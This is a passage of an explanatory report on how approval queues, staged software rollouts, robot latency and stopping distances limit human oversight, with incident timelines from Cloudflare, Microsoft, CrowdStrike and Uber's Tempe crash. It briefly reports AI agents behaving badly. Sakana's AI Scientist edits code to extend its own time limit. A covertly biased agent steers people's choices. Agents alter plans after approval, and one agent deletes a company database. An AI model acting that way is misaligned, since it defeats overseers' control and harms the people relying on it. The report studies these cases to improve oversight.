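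Updating the plan when a reviewer opens it doesn't help if the agent changes the plan after approval. Agents often do this when they meet an error or find that information is missing, as Passi and Singh describe in *The Oversight Fallacy*, their research for the institute Data & Society.

Retries cause a similar problem, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains. When ordinary payment software loses its connection, it can send the same request again with the same key, so the bank recognises the duplicate and ignores it. An AI agent instead generates the request afresh. The new version may have different content and may not match a key derived from the original, and the person who approved the first request has not seen it.

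One remedy is to attach the approval to a digital fingerprint of the exact request and give it an expiry time. Any change to the request, even a harmless rewording, then cancels the approval, and each cancelled approval adds another item to the queue.

### Approval by habit

Reviewers who have found nothing wrong in a hundred plans may stop looking closely at the next one. Because quicker reviews shorten the queue, a manager who watches only the waiting time would see an improvement. If the reviewer who receives 5.7 plans an hour spends five minutes on each instead of ten, μ doubles to 12 plans an hour and the average time to a verdict falls from 3 hours 20 minutes to under ten minutes.

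A high rate of accepted permission requests does not prove that people approve by habit. If one request in 200 is harmful, a user who accepts everything unread decides correctly 99.5% of the time, and a careful user accepts nearly as many requests. The approvals without comments that He and colleagues counted are ambiguous in the same way, because a reviewer may have read a good change carefully and had nothing to add.

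Pistillo and colleagues cite a more relevant 2026 trial at Anthropic, in which people made decisions with the help of an AI agent secretly assigned to favour one of the options. They chose that option 86% of the time. The trial measured choices between options, not how often people click "allow", and the result means less if many of them would have picked the same option without the agent. Still, the agent that proposes an action often writes the explanation that the reviewer reads, so a persuasive agent could influence approvals in the same way.

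Planted faults can help show whether reviewers approve an AI's actions out of habit or justified trust. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the X-ray images of airport screeners to see how many they spot. Pistillo and colleagues propose the same kind of test for people who review AI agents. Apollo Research has already tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI with planted failures, but neither company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. An acceptance rate of 99% is no cause for concern if reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted faults, but it is if they catch only four. The test would probably overstate how well they usually perform, since people who suspect a test pay more attention.

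### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh argue that developers find it easier to add a confirmation prompt than to give users a usable account of what an agent has done. In their fieldwork, they observed biologists and computer scientists testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can carry out routine analyses in computational biology. Passi and Singh distinguish between steering an agent before it starts work, monitoring it during the work and auditing the work afterward.

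One test asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. Its results were within the permitted tolerance, so a check of the output alone would have passed them. When the team went through the steps, they found that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

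An audit like this takes time, even when the task is a quiz question. Passi and Singh describe an experiment in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to work out which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. A person needs about 30 minutes to read them, which is as long as the entire hold in the queue example.

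A well-chosen display can make review much quicker. In another task, the agent had to decide from video data when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, first plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. These alternate when a fly walks, so if the two curves don't alternate, something has gone wrong. But the plot doesn't reveal every error. Python starts counting at zero and MATLAB at one, and an agent that overlooks this when moving data between the two languages can shift every label by one video frame while the curves still look right.

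Steering takes work because somebody has to write the instructions. The team disagreed about how much of the method to put in the prompt. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with a minimal prompt, but a detailed one made it more expensive to run. The team also worried that a detailed prompt would reveal the solution and spoil the test. That wouldn't matter to a scientist who just wants the analysis done, but they would object to spending the morning writing instructions for a job that was supposed to save time.

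These few cases come from one laboratory, where the team examined outputs and logs after each run, without the pressure of a live one. They show how errors get past a check, but not how often. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using a Claude model to read each log and locate the original fault. Although the typical fault entered 18% of the way through the run, a person who read the initial plan could have caught at most about two in five. Only 37 of the faults arose while someone was defining the task or an agent was planning, and the other 58 arose during execution or later phases. Someone monitoring the runs would have had more opportunities to catch the error, because in 72% of them the log contained evidence against it before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on that evidence.

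### When faster planning leaves more time

Planning time cancelled out of the recall condition because the length of the hold stayed the same. If execution instead starts at a fixed time, the hold is the time left after planning, so each minute saved in planning gives the reviewer another minute.

A water utility might get a demand forecast at 8:00 and start a new pumping schedule at 16:00. An engineer who draws up the schedule by hand needs seven hours, which leaves one hour for review. An AI system that needs ten minutes leaves 7 hours 50 minutes. The utility can use this time to simulate how the schedule would handle a burst main, compare it with two alternatives or ask a second engineer to check it.

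Faster planning also leaves time to reject a plan. If a reviewer finds a serious mistake in the handmade schedule at 15:30, there is no time to make another, so the utility has to patch it or keep the old one. With the AI system, making a new plan and reviewing it for half an hour takes 40 minutes, so 12 such rounds fit in the eight hours. A reviewer who can send a plan back without missing the start has less reason to approve it despite a mistake.

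The utility can easily lose this advantage. One engineer can review 15 schedules before 16:00 at half an hour each, so if the AI system writes one for each of 40 pumping stations, 25 go unread. Managers may also decide to start a schedule at 9:00 because it is ready at 8:10, which leaves 50 minutes for review, less than the engineers had before. And a schedule written in the early morning needs another check against the afternoon's data before the pumps start.

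### Approving actions, plans or limits

How much a person has to review also depends on what they approve. Suppose a group of agents produces 12 plans an hour, each with 20 actions, and one in six plans exceeds a limit the supervisor set in advance.

| The person approves | Arrivals per hour | Reviews possible per hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, 20 seconds each | 240 | 180 | Backlog grows by 60 actions an hour |
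| Every plan, 10 minutes each | 12 | 6 | Backlog grows by 6 plans an hour |
| Only plans that exceed an advance limit, 10 minutes each | 2 | 6 | Average verdict after 15 minutes, and 10 plans an hour go unread |

Approvals have the least time to become outdated when a person reviews each action just before it happens. But the person sees little of the context. An agent may read a customer table, write a file and upload it, and each step can look ordinary even if together they publish the customers' addresses. Frequent prompts also encourage people to approve actions out of habit.

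Someone who reads the whole plan can notice where the file is going. Their approval holds only while the agent follows the plan, so the software has to stop the agent if it deviates. A person can also approve the plan but decide separately on one irreversible step, such as the final payment.

When limits are set in advance, the actions they permit don't have to queue for review. A cap on total spending also covers orders that accumulate before any of their effects appear. But such limits depend on how well the person setting them anticipates what could go wrong. No limit on spending or file access would have stopped the agent from using one fly to represent the group.

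An agent may also try to change the limit. Passi and Singh describe a case from the company Sakana AI's tests of The AI Scientist, a system that automates research. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A limit therefore has to be set in software that the agent has no permission to change.

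## Software deployment: effects within seconds

A new version of an online service can start running within seconds of its release and reach customers on every continent within a minute. Software companies worked at this speed long before AI agents wrote their code. Several have published the exact times at which a bad change was released, triggered an alarm and was rolled back, so this section can use real figures for the recall and halt conditions.

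### From commit to production

Merging a reviewed change into the main code starts a *pipeline*, a chain of programs that builds the software, tests it and installs it in production (the servers that customers use). Each step adds delay.

| Step | What takes time | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and approval | Programs test the change and a colleague reads it | H |
| Release and propagation | The first server receives the change and runs it, then the others follow | L up to the first effect, then part of E |
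| Symptoms | Errors build up until an alarm sounds | D |
| Diagnosis | An engineer works out which change is to blame | R |
| Rollback | The servers return to the previous version | S |

The hold used to be much longer. *Going faster with continuous delivery*, an article from Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, describes an internal study from the years before Amazon automated these steps. A change took 16 days on average to reach production. Building and deploying it took less than an hour, but for almost 14 days it waited for someone to start a build, run tests or deploy it. That wait was an unplanned hold, like the night an order spent in the purchasing clerk's tray.

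In *Automating safe, hands-off deployments* (2020), the engineer Clare Liguori explains how AWS works without that wait. The code review before merging is the last time an engineer has to approve a change, and usually nobody watches the deployment. So besides checking that the code is correct, reviewers ask whether the existing alarms would catch a fault and whether the team could roll the change back.

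### Twenty-five minutes at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, blocking attacks and delivering pages. According to the company's timeline (Cloudflare, 2025), its outage on 5 December 2025 began while it was protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. To do this, engineers gradually rolled out a change that made the firewall hold more of each web request in memory. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they switched the tool off with a second change.

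The second change went through a configuration system that sent every change to the whole network within seconds rather than gradually. On servers running an older version of Cloudflare's software, the change triggered an error, and visitors saw blank pages. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. The cause was an ordinary programming mistake that had gone unnoticed for years, not AI. This report includes the case for its timings.

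| Time (UTC) | Event | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 08:47 | Change released, first errors | L: seconds |
| 08:48 | Change on the whole network | |
| 08:50 | Automated alert | D: about 3 minutes |
| 09:11 | Engineers revert the change | R: up to 21 minutes |
| 09:12 | All traffic restored | S: at least 1 minute |

The change could not be recalled after release because the revert alone needed about a minute to spread, so even an immediate objection would have come too late. A halt was possible but took 25 minutes, 21 of which passed between the alert and the revert.

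Cloudflare identified the problem soon after the change went out, but staff spent part of the 21 minutes waiting for access. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's recovery plan, reports that the company's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. This wait counts toward S, because better diagnosis would not shorten it. The published times do not separate waiting from thinking, so 21 minutes is an upper limit for R.

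A longer plan review might not have helped. The engineers used a kill switch, which quickly disables a misbehaving firewall rule. They followed a standard procedure that had worked several times before, but never on this type of rule. The mistake was in old code that the change did not touch, so a reviewer would have seen only a routine request to turn off an internal tool.

An outage does more harm the longer it lasts and the more traffic it affects. Losing 28% of traffic for 25 minutes is equivalent to losing all of it for 7 minutes. The table compares this with an automatic revert, which would start at the alert and finish a minute later, and with a release that first went to 1% of the network.

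| Equivalent loss of all traffic | People revert, 25 minutes in total | Automatic revert, 4 minutes in total |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network at once | 7 minutes | 67 seconds |
| First 1% of the network only | 4 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

Deploying to a small group of servers first reduces the harm more than an automatic revert does, even if people respond no faster than they did that morning. The estimate assumes that a fault on 1% of the servers would have set off the alert just as quickly. Even if the fault had lasted a full hour in that group, the loss would have been only about 10 seconds.

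### How a staged rollout works

A *staged rollout* releases a change to a small group first, and to larger groups only if the first group stays healthy. AWS, for example, divides its network into geographic Regions, and each Region into Availability Zones, which are separate groups of data centres. In 2020 it had 24 Regions and 76 zones. Updating them one at a time would have taken weeks, so its pipelines group Regions into waves of increasing size.

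Before the first wave, the pipeline installs the change in a copy of the production system and tests it there. Each wave then starts with a single server or a similarly small unit, which typically handles at most 10% of the requests in its Region or zone. If that unit stays healthy, the pipeline replaces the rest in batches of up to a third, one zone at a time within each Region. It then waits while alarms continue to monitor for problems, a period engineers call *bake time*.

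| Stage in AWS's example | Who receives the change | Minimum wait afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start of every wave | One server or similar unit | 1 hour |
| Wave 1 | One Region with few requests | 12 hours |
| Wave 2 | One busy Region | 2 to 4 hours |
| Wave 3 | Three Regions | 2 to 4 hours |
| Wave 4 | Up to 12 Regions | 2 to 4 hours |
| Wave 5 | All remaining Regions | 2 to 4 hours |

As of 2020, these minimum waits added up to between 25 and 33 hours. With further waits for individual zones and Regions, a typical change took four or five business days to deploy worldwide, and changes to larger or more critical services took longer.

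The quiet Region comes first because a fault there affects few customers, and the busy Region comes second because its customers are likely to use every part of the new code. Some pipelines also wait for a minimum number of requests, such as 100 calls to a particular function. A fault that affects 1% of calls has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 calls, but a fault that affects 0.1% has only about a 10% chance. Rarer faults therefore tend to appear in later waves, where they reach more customers.

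Throughout the deployment and the wait, the pipeline checks measures such as error rates, response times and processor load. If one crosses its threshold, the pipeline reinstalls the previous version without human approval. The same alarm pages the engineer on call, who often finds the rollback already in progress. The first server needs its own alarm because, if it handles 10% of a Region's requests and fails on 5% of them, the Region's overall error rate rises by only half a percentage point.

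Waiting gives people time as well. Each new wave is a separate release, and the bake time is its hold. The next wave escapes the fault if

**D + R + S ≤ bake time**

Cloudflare's engineers took 25 minutes to deal with the fault, less than the hour AWS waits after deploying to its first server. With the same wait, they could have kept the fault in the first group without working any faster.

AWS also schedules deployments for times when R is short. Its pipelines do not start deployments at night, at weekends or on office holidays, because on-call engineers take longer to respond then. Many teams exclude Fridays and late afternoons too. Under this rule, a change that an agent finishes at three in the morning waits until people are at work.

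For an urgent security fix, a team can shorten the bake time. The change still passes through every stage. Very experienced engineers review it first, the team keeps other changes out of the pipeline, and someone watches the deployment.

### Staging configuration changes with Snapstone

Before December 2025, Cloudflare already released new software versions in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on the free plan. The system could revert a release automatically. Configuration changes bypassed this process. They alter settings that running software reads, so they need no new version, and Cloudflare wanted them to spread fast enough to block new attacks. An outage of more than two hours on 18 November 2025 began with such a change, an automatic update to the data behind a machine-learning system that detects bots.

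In 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had built Snapstone, a system for the staged rollout of configuration changes. Snapstone bundles a change into a package, releases it gradually, monitors the servers that receive it and reverts it if they become unhealthy. Teams can define what counts as one package, from a data file like the one in November to a single control flag like the one in December. When engineers discover that another kind of setting is dangerous, they can add it to Snapstone instead of building a new rollout process.

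Cloudflare now releases most of its internal configuration changes gradually. This has a drawback when the change is itself a defence, because the last customers to receive it stay exposed the longest. Cloudflare says in its recovery plan that near-instant deployment is often useful but rarely necessary.

Stop commands pose a similar problem, because hours of staging would make them arrive too late, but an untested one could take down the whole network. AWS recommends *feature flags*, settings that let a team turn off a troublesome feature without reinstalling the old version. Flags make S very short, but changing one is also a configuration change, and the December outage began with a kill switch. Some AWS teams compromise by rolling back faster than they release, installing new code on 5% of their servers at a time but restoring the old code on 33% at a time.

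Cloudflare also shortened the wait for access by creating backup ways to log in to 18 key services. In April 2026, it held a drill in which more than 200 employees practised using them.

### When a fault outlasts the wait

Bake time helps only if the fault appears before the wait ends. On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes. Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a fix for its network gateways, the servers that pass users' traffic to services such as email. Microsoft began deploying the fix in July, in stages over several weeks. The fix then ran worldwide for more than three months with no visible problem.

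The fix contained a fault that could make a server freeze under certain loads. About fifteen hours before the outage, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the same gateways. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), planned maintenance had already taken nearly 14% of the gateway's server capacity out of service. When North American traffic reached its daily peak, servers began to freeze. Automatic systems redirected users from the frozen servers to healthy ones, which became overloaded in turn. The fault spread across the fleet in less than two hours, and at the worst point more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

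The first harmful effect came more than three months after release, so L was longer than in any other case here. Microsoft had that whole time to recall the release, but nobody knew there was a reason to.

A monitor picked up connection problems at 16:03 UTC, 17 minutes before the official start of the outage. But stopping the outage was slow, because the usual rollback tools could not quickly revert a change from July. Engineers had to confirm the cause, write an update, take large groups of servers out of service and install the update on them. Servers that had restarted earlier froze again under the waiting traffic. The impact lasted until 16:10 the next day, and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* notes that Microsoft declared the incident resolved only on 14 November, after further monitoring and work on the email backlog. *Microsoft Declared "Code Red" Alert After Historic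 Service Outage* (Giret, 2026) reports that the company plans changes so that it can address major outages within an hour.

A simple model shows how little a longer wait would have helped. If the conditions that trigger a fault occur at random, on average once every τ days, the chance that they occur during a wait of t days is

**P(fault appears) = 1 − e^(−t/τ)**

| Trigger occurs on average | 1-hour wait | 12-hour wait | 5-day rollout |
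|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 63% | over 99.9% | almost 100% |
| Every day | 4% | 39% | 99% |
| Every 120 days | 0.03% | 0.4% | 4% |

A company would have to wait about a year before each wave to have a 95% chance of catching the last kind of fault. Recreating the trigger in a test takes far less time. This fault was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had mostly run its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores.

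### When stopping the spread does not repair the damage

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how the company released a faulty configuration file for Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27. The file supplied 21 values where the software expected 20, and the mismatch crashed the machines. An automated checker should have rejected the file, but it was also faulty.

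In those 78 minutes the file affected 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) puts this at less than 1% of all Windows machines. That is an average of about 109,000 devices a minute. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but those that had crashed still needed repair. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says that repairs were manual at first and that automated techniques were available from 22 July. More than 97% of the company's Windows installations were online again by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines back in use was probably lower.

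The halt condition applies differently to one machine and to the whole population. A single computer crashed when it loaded the file, so E was close to zero and no response could have saved it. Across the population, each minute sooner that CrowdStrike withdrew the file would have spared more machines. At the average rate at which machines were affected, withdrawing it after ten minutes would still have left more than a million needing repair. The number would probably have been higher, because computers that were already online could have received the file first.

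Like Cloudflare, CrowdStrike released its main software in stages, starting with its own employees. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent configuration files of this type to everyone at once. The company has since staged their rollout too and given customers more control over when they receive them.

Releasing the update to 1% of computers first would still have crashed 85,000 of them. When a bad change can cut off the connection needed to repair it, the first group has to be small enough for staff to repair by hand. A team that can restore 50 machines a day might start with 50, even if its monitoring software could handle thousands. Rollback also doesn't restore lost data, as when an AI agent deleted the database of the software company PocketOS. Deletions therefore need their own delay.

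### What a person can decide, and when

People have no useful decision to make in the seconds between release and the first effect. Before release, they can take as long as they like to review the change, provided the pipeline waits for their decision. They can reject the change or set advance limits on how it goes out, including the size of the first group to receive it, the length of each wait, and the alarms that will trigger a rollback. Reviewers can set these limits without having found a fault in the change.

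Cloudflare now supports that review with AI tools that check code against the company's written engineering rules. Possible violations require an additional manual review. Cloudflare believes these rules would have caught the mistakes behind both of its 2025 outages before release. That is plausible, but the company wrote some of the rules in response to those mistakes, so they may be less effective against a new kind of fault.

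Between deployment waves, a person has hours to decide and can judge the change from real traffic. Automatic rollback handles faults that cross a threshold. An engineer can act on less clear signs, such as customer complaints doubling while error rates look normal, and hold back the next wave while someone investigates. The best time to do this at AWS is after the first wave, because 12 hours is long enough to investigate properly and most customers have not yet received the change.

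After a rollback, customers are using the old version again, so engineers usually have time to find the cause, decide whether to release a corrected version and check whether other changes contain the same mistake. The exception is a change that closed a security hole, because rolling it back reopens the hole.

Agents that deploy many times a day reduce the time for all of these decisions. Cloudflare started more than 50 deployments of one system in seven days, or about one every 3 hours and 20 minutes, and their waves often overlapped. It has not reported how many of these came from agents, but the number of decisions doesn't depend on who writes the code. If agents merge 20 changes each working day and each takes four or five working days to go worldwide, 80 to 100 are in progress at once. Approving each change at five wave boundaries would require 100 decisions a day. At ten minutes per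 decision, that is nearly 17 hours of work a day, so people can review changes at only a few boundaries without creating the backlog described earlier.

The pipeline can bundle waiting changes and release them together, but larger bundles are more likely to be rolled back and harder to diagnose. If each change has a 1% chance of causing a rollback, a bundle of 10 has a chance of about 10% and a bundle of 50 about 40%. A rollback removes the good changes along with the bad one. Engineers can find the bad change among 50 by repeatedly testing half of the remaining candidates, which takes up to six rounds. If each round requires an hour's wait on the first server, the search can take six hours, during which the agents may finish another 15 changes. Smaller bundles avoid much of this work, but they need a pipeline that can handle more rollouts at once.

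Agents can also respond to a rollback faster than people. An agent that receives the rollback as an error message may submit a revised version within minutes, and another if that fails. The first group of customers would then experience every failed attempt. A company can prevent this by blocking new releases of the same change after a rollback until a person has seen the cause. It can also give agents access only to the staged pipeline, so that only a person can use the instant channel for emergencies.

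## Robots and vehicles: motion within seconds

A robot arm or a car can injure someone less than a second after its first wrong movement, and nobody can undo a collision the way a software company can reinstall the old version after a bad release. E in the halt condition is therefore very short, so whatever stops the machine has to respond faster than a person usually can.

### Layers that work at different speeds

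Engineers commonly divide the control of a robot into layers.

| Layer | What it decides | How often | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task planning | Which jobs to do, in what order | Every few seconds to minutes | Clear the table, then load the dishwasher |
| Movement | Where the arm or wheels go next | Every few tenths of a second to seconds | Reach for the cup from the left |
| Motor control | How hard each motor pushes | Every few milliseconds | Hold the elbow at 42 degrees |

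Many research robots now use a *vision-language-action model* for the movement layer. *VLALagBench* (2026) describes how one part of the model processes camera images and a written instruction, and another part, the action expert, predicts the robot's next movements.

In robotics, a large model often needs more time to compute a movement than the motors need to start it. *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026) presents a model for steering a robotic endoscope, a flexible camera that doctors use inside the body, and compares it with four other models.

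| Model | New inputs processed per second | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 17.7 | 57 ms |
| π0.5 | 15.7 | 64 ms |
| EndoVLA-OOV | 14.3 | 70 ms |
| OpenVLA | 5.2 | 191 ms |
| EndoVLA | 1.5 | 676 ms |

The endoscope's motor loop sends 20 commands a second, so none of the five models could supply them one at a time. Factory robots need commands even faster. *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026) reports that most of these models make 3 to 10 decisions a second, while industrial controllers run at 500 commands a second or more. The rates depend on the computer and set-up. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports about 150 ms for π0.5, more than twice the figure in the table.

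### Moving on old information

To bridge this gap, the model predicts an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future movements, from a single observation. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a chunk typically covers 0.5 to 2 seconds.

The simplest robots finish a chunk of actions, then stand still while the model computes the next one. *FutureRTC* (2026) describes the result as accurate but stop-and-go. With a delay of 150 ms, a robot that takes 20 steps a second pauses for three steps after every eight, so it spends 27% of its time waiting.

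Other robots keep carrying out the old chunk while the model works on the next. The two chunks may not fit together, because the model computes the new one from an image taken before the robot's latest movements. A method called real-time chunking leaves unchanged the movements that the robot will make during the computation and has the model plan the rest to continue from them. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a version that needs less computation on robots that built boxes and made espresso, and found no loss of speed or task performance.

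Smooth movement can hide how old the robot's information is. *vla.simd* (2026) shows that every movement is based on an observation at least as old as the model's delay. For example, a robot might make 30 movements a second, with a delay of 150 ms and a new observation every half second. The delay rounds up to five steps, so the first movement the robot uses from each chunk of planned movements is based on an image 167 ms old. The last is based on an image 633 ms old.

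If a person steps in front of this robot just after it takes an image, the robot takes its next image half a second later and starts its new movements 167 ms after that. A robot travelling at 2 m/s covers about 1.3 m in that time, and it begins to avoid the person only if the model has interpreted the image correctly. *FASTER* (2026) notes that work on real-time models has focused on smooth transitions between chunks and often overlooked reaction time.

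Partway through a chunk of planned actions, only the robot's motor control layer responds to a disturbance. It holds the commanded position whether or not that is appropriate, so an arm that runs into someone's shoulder may push harder.

A high rate of commands can make a system seem quicker to respond to new information than it is. The endoscope model produces 20 movements for each input, which in theory allows 285 movements a second, but it takes in only about 14 new observations a second.

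Nobody can review plans at this level. A robot that starts a new chunk of movements every second produces 3,600 chunks an hour, and waiting for approval of each one would leave it standing still most of the day. The robot would also be acting on even older observations when it moved.

### Stopping distance

A moving machine covers some distance before its brakes take effect and some more while it slows down. If v is its speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration, then

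**stopping distance = v × t + v²/(2a)**

Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 m/s, and a person watching it needs 1.5 seconds to notice an obstacle, decide and press the stop button. The robot covers 3 m in that time. Braking at 2 m/s² takes another second and adds 1 m, for a total of 4 m. If a sensor triggers the same brakes after 0.1 seconds, the robot stops in 1.2 m.

| Speed | Person responds in 1.5 s | Sensor responds in 0.1 s |
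|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.39 m | 0.04 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.81 m | 0.11 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.75 m | 0.35 m |
| 2 m/s | 4.0 m | 1.2 m |

At 2 m/s, doubling the deceleration shortens the stopping distance by half a metre, whether a sensor or a person triggers the braking. That is over 40% of the total distance when the sensor does it, but only an eighth when the person does.

A response time of 1.5 seconds is also optimistic. The most watchful drivers in the 2015 takeover experiment took slightly longer than that to brake, and a few responses take much longer than most. If one response in twenty takes 3 seconds or more, the robot needs at least 7 m to stop in those cases.

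Faster execution makes it harder for people to intervene in time. *Same Path, Less Time* presents a method for making a robot follow its planned path faster and without pauses. A robot that moves 1.5 times as fast needs 2.25 times the braking distance, but someone reviewing its planned path would see no difference.

### How safety standards turn delay into distance

Machine safety engineers use the same reasoning to decide how far from a dangerous machine to put a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when someone breaks them. The usual formula, from the standard ISO 13855, is

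**S = K × T + C**

In this formula, S is the minimum permitted distance between the sensor and the danger, not the stop latency. K is the approach speed of a person or hand, T is the time from the sensor's reaction until the machine is safe, and C is an allowance for how far someone can reach before the sensor reacts.

The 2010 edition of the standard is no longer current. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) replaced it in November 2024, and Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the new formula as

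**S = (K × T) + DDS + Z**

DDS is the reaching distance formerly called C, according to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation. Z is a further allowance for factors such as measurement errors and brakes that weaken with age. K is 1,600 mm/s for someone walking and 2,000 mm/s for a hand or arm. If the higher value gives a distance above 500 mm, engineers may use the lower one instead, as long as the resulting distance is at least 500 mm.

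Suppose a press needs 0.3 seconds to stop and the two allowances add up to 100 mm. With the hand speed, S is 700 mm, so the engineer may recalculate with the walking speed and put the curtain 580 mm away. Each additional tenth of a second of delay moves the curtain back 160 mm. When measuring T on a new machine, the engineer has to use the longest of ten measurements, which is stricter than using the average.

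T includes no time for a person to notice or decide. The standard assumes that the person walking towards the danger does nothing to avoid it and that no colleague presses a button.

If the machine moves, the gap also has to cover the machine's travel. The warehouse robot's automatic sensor and brakes together take 1.1 seconds. A walker covers 1.76 m in that time and the robot 1.2 m, so the robot has to react when they are about 3 m apart, before any allowances. If the robot relied on its human supervisor, the delay would be 2.5 seconds and the gap 8 m, and few warehouse aisles have a clear view of 8 m at every corner.

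*Collaborative robots*, which share an unfenced workspace with people, can adjust their speed to their distance from people. Robot engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. ISO 13855 now uses the name "speed and separation control" and defines it as a safety function that keeps the required distance by changing the machine's speed or path as people move. The same assumptions about sensor, brakes and walking speed give the following limits for the example robot, again without allowances.

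| Distance to the nearest person | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 3 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.16 m or less | 0 |

A robot under this kind of control can use any movement model, even a slow or unreliable one, because the speed limit doesn't depend on the model's output. But the limit protects a person only if the sensor detects them and they behave as ISO 13855 assumes. The standard leaves out people who run, jump or fall, and covers only those aged 14 and over. A household robot that shares a kitchen with a toddler therefore needs other limits, such as one on the force of its arm.

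### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
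| 5.2 to 2.7 s | The classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | The software classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 s | It classifies her as an unknown object and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | It recognises that she is in the car's path and that steering around her is no longer possible |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 s | An alert sounds and the car begins a gradual slowdown |
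| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer |
| 0.7 s after impact | The operator brakes |

The sensors detected the woman early, but the software couldn't predict her path. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions. It then treated her as stationary, or as driving along the next lane if it had classified her as a vehicle for long enough.

At 1.2 seconds, the software began what Uber called *action suppression*. It withheld emergency braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software gave the operator no alert when the delay began.

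Uber's software in effect delayed the stop instead of a risky action, so the car travelled about 19 m further during the delay.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the collision. The software limited its braking to 7 m/s². At that rate, a car needs about 27 m to stop from 43 mph, and only about 22 m remained. Earlier braking could still have reduced the force of the impact, but Uber had not designed the software to brake hard when it could no longer avoid a crash. The car's maker, Volvo, had fitted its own system for avoiding collisions with pedestrians, but it was off because it was designed to turn off during Uber's tests.

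The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help the operator. Drivers in the 2015 experiment needed more than three times as long just to look at the road. An operator who was already watching the road had a better chance. At about 45 mph, someone who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs roughly 59 m to stop, so the response had to begin at least 2.9 seconds before impact. The radar had first detected the woman 2.7 seconds before that deadline.

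But the operator was streaming a television show on a phone and had looked down about 6 seconds before the crash. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. Uber had recently cut the crew from two people to one. Its instructions were hard to follow, since operators had to keep their hands and feet ready over the controls but intervene only when a collision was imminent. At 45 mph, a car travels about 20 m during each second that the operator waits to be certain.

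Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as the system's limits allow even if a crash is unavoidable. Fortune (2019) reports that, according to Uber, the new version would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. Starting that early, braking at under 3 m/s² would have been enough to avoid the crash. This is Uber's estimate for a case its engineers had studied closely, but the arithmetic supports the general point that recognizing a hazard early helps more than braking hard.

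### Ten seconds to take over

UN rules for automated lane keeping give the driver far more time than Uber's alert did. Regulation 157, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, covers cars that drive themselves at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Under the version in force since January 2023, the car issues a *transition demand* when it needs the driver to take over. It must keep driving while it waits, and escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a *minimum risk manoeuvre* to stop, which normally begins at least ten seconds after the first warning.

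The car switches on its hazard lights and slows at no more than about 4 m/s². From 130 km/h, it covers 361 m during the ten seconds and at least another 163 m while braking, so it needs 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre in total. If it knows about an event in advance, such as the end of the permitted road, it has to issue the demand early enough to stop before that point without help.

Ten seconds is slightly more than the 8.65 seconds obtained by adding the average takeover time and recommended buffer in the review by Liang and colleagues. The rules also require the car to check that the driver is available before it needs one, by detecting at least two signs, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If the driver fell asleep, the car would give a warning and then, if the driver didn't respond within 15 seconds, issue a transition demand. When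 a demand begins, the car also shuts off any film or game on its built-in displays, though this rule wouldn't have affected the phone in Tempe.

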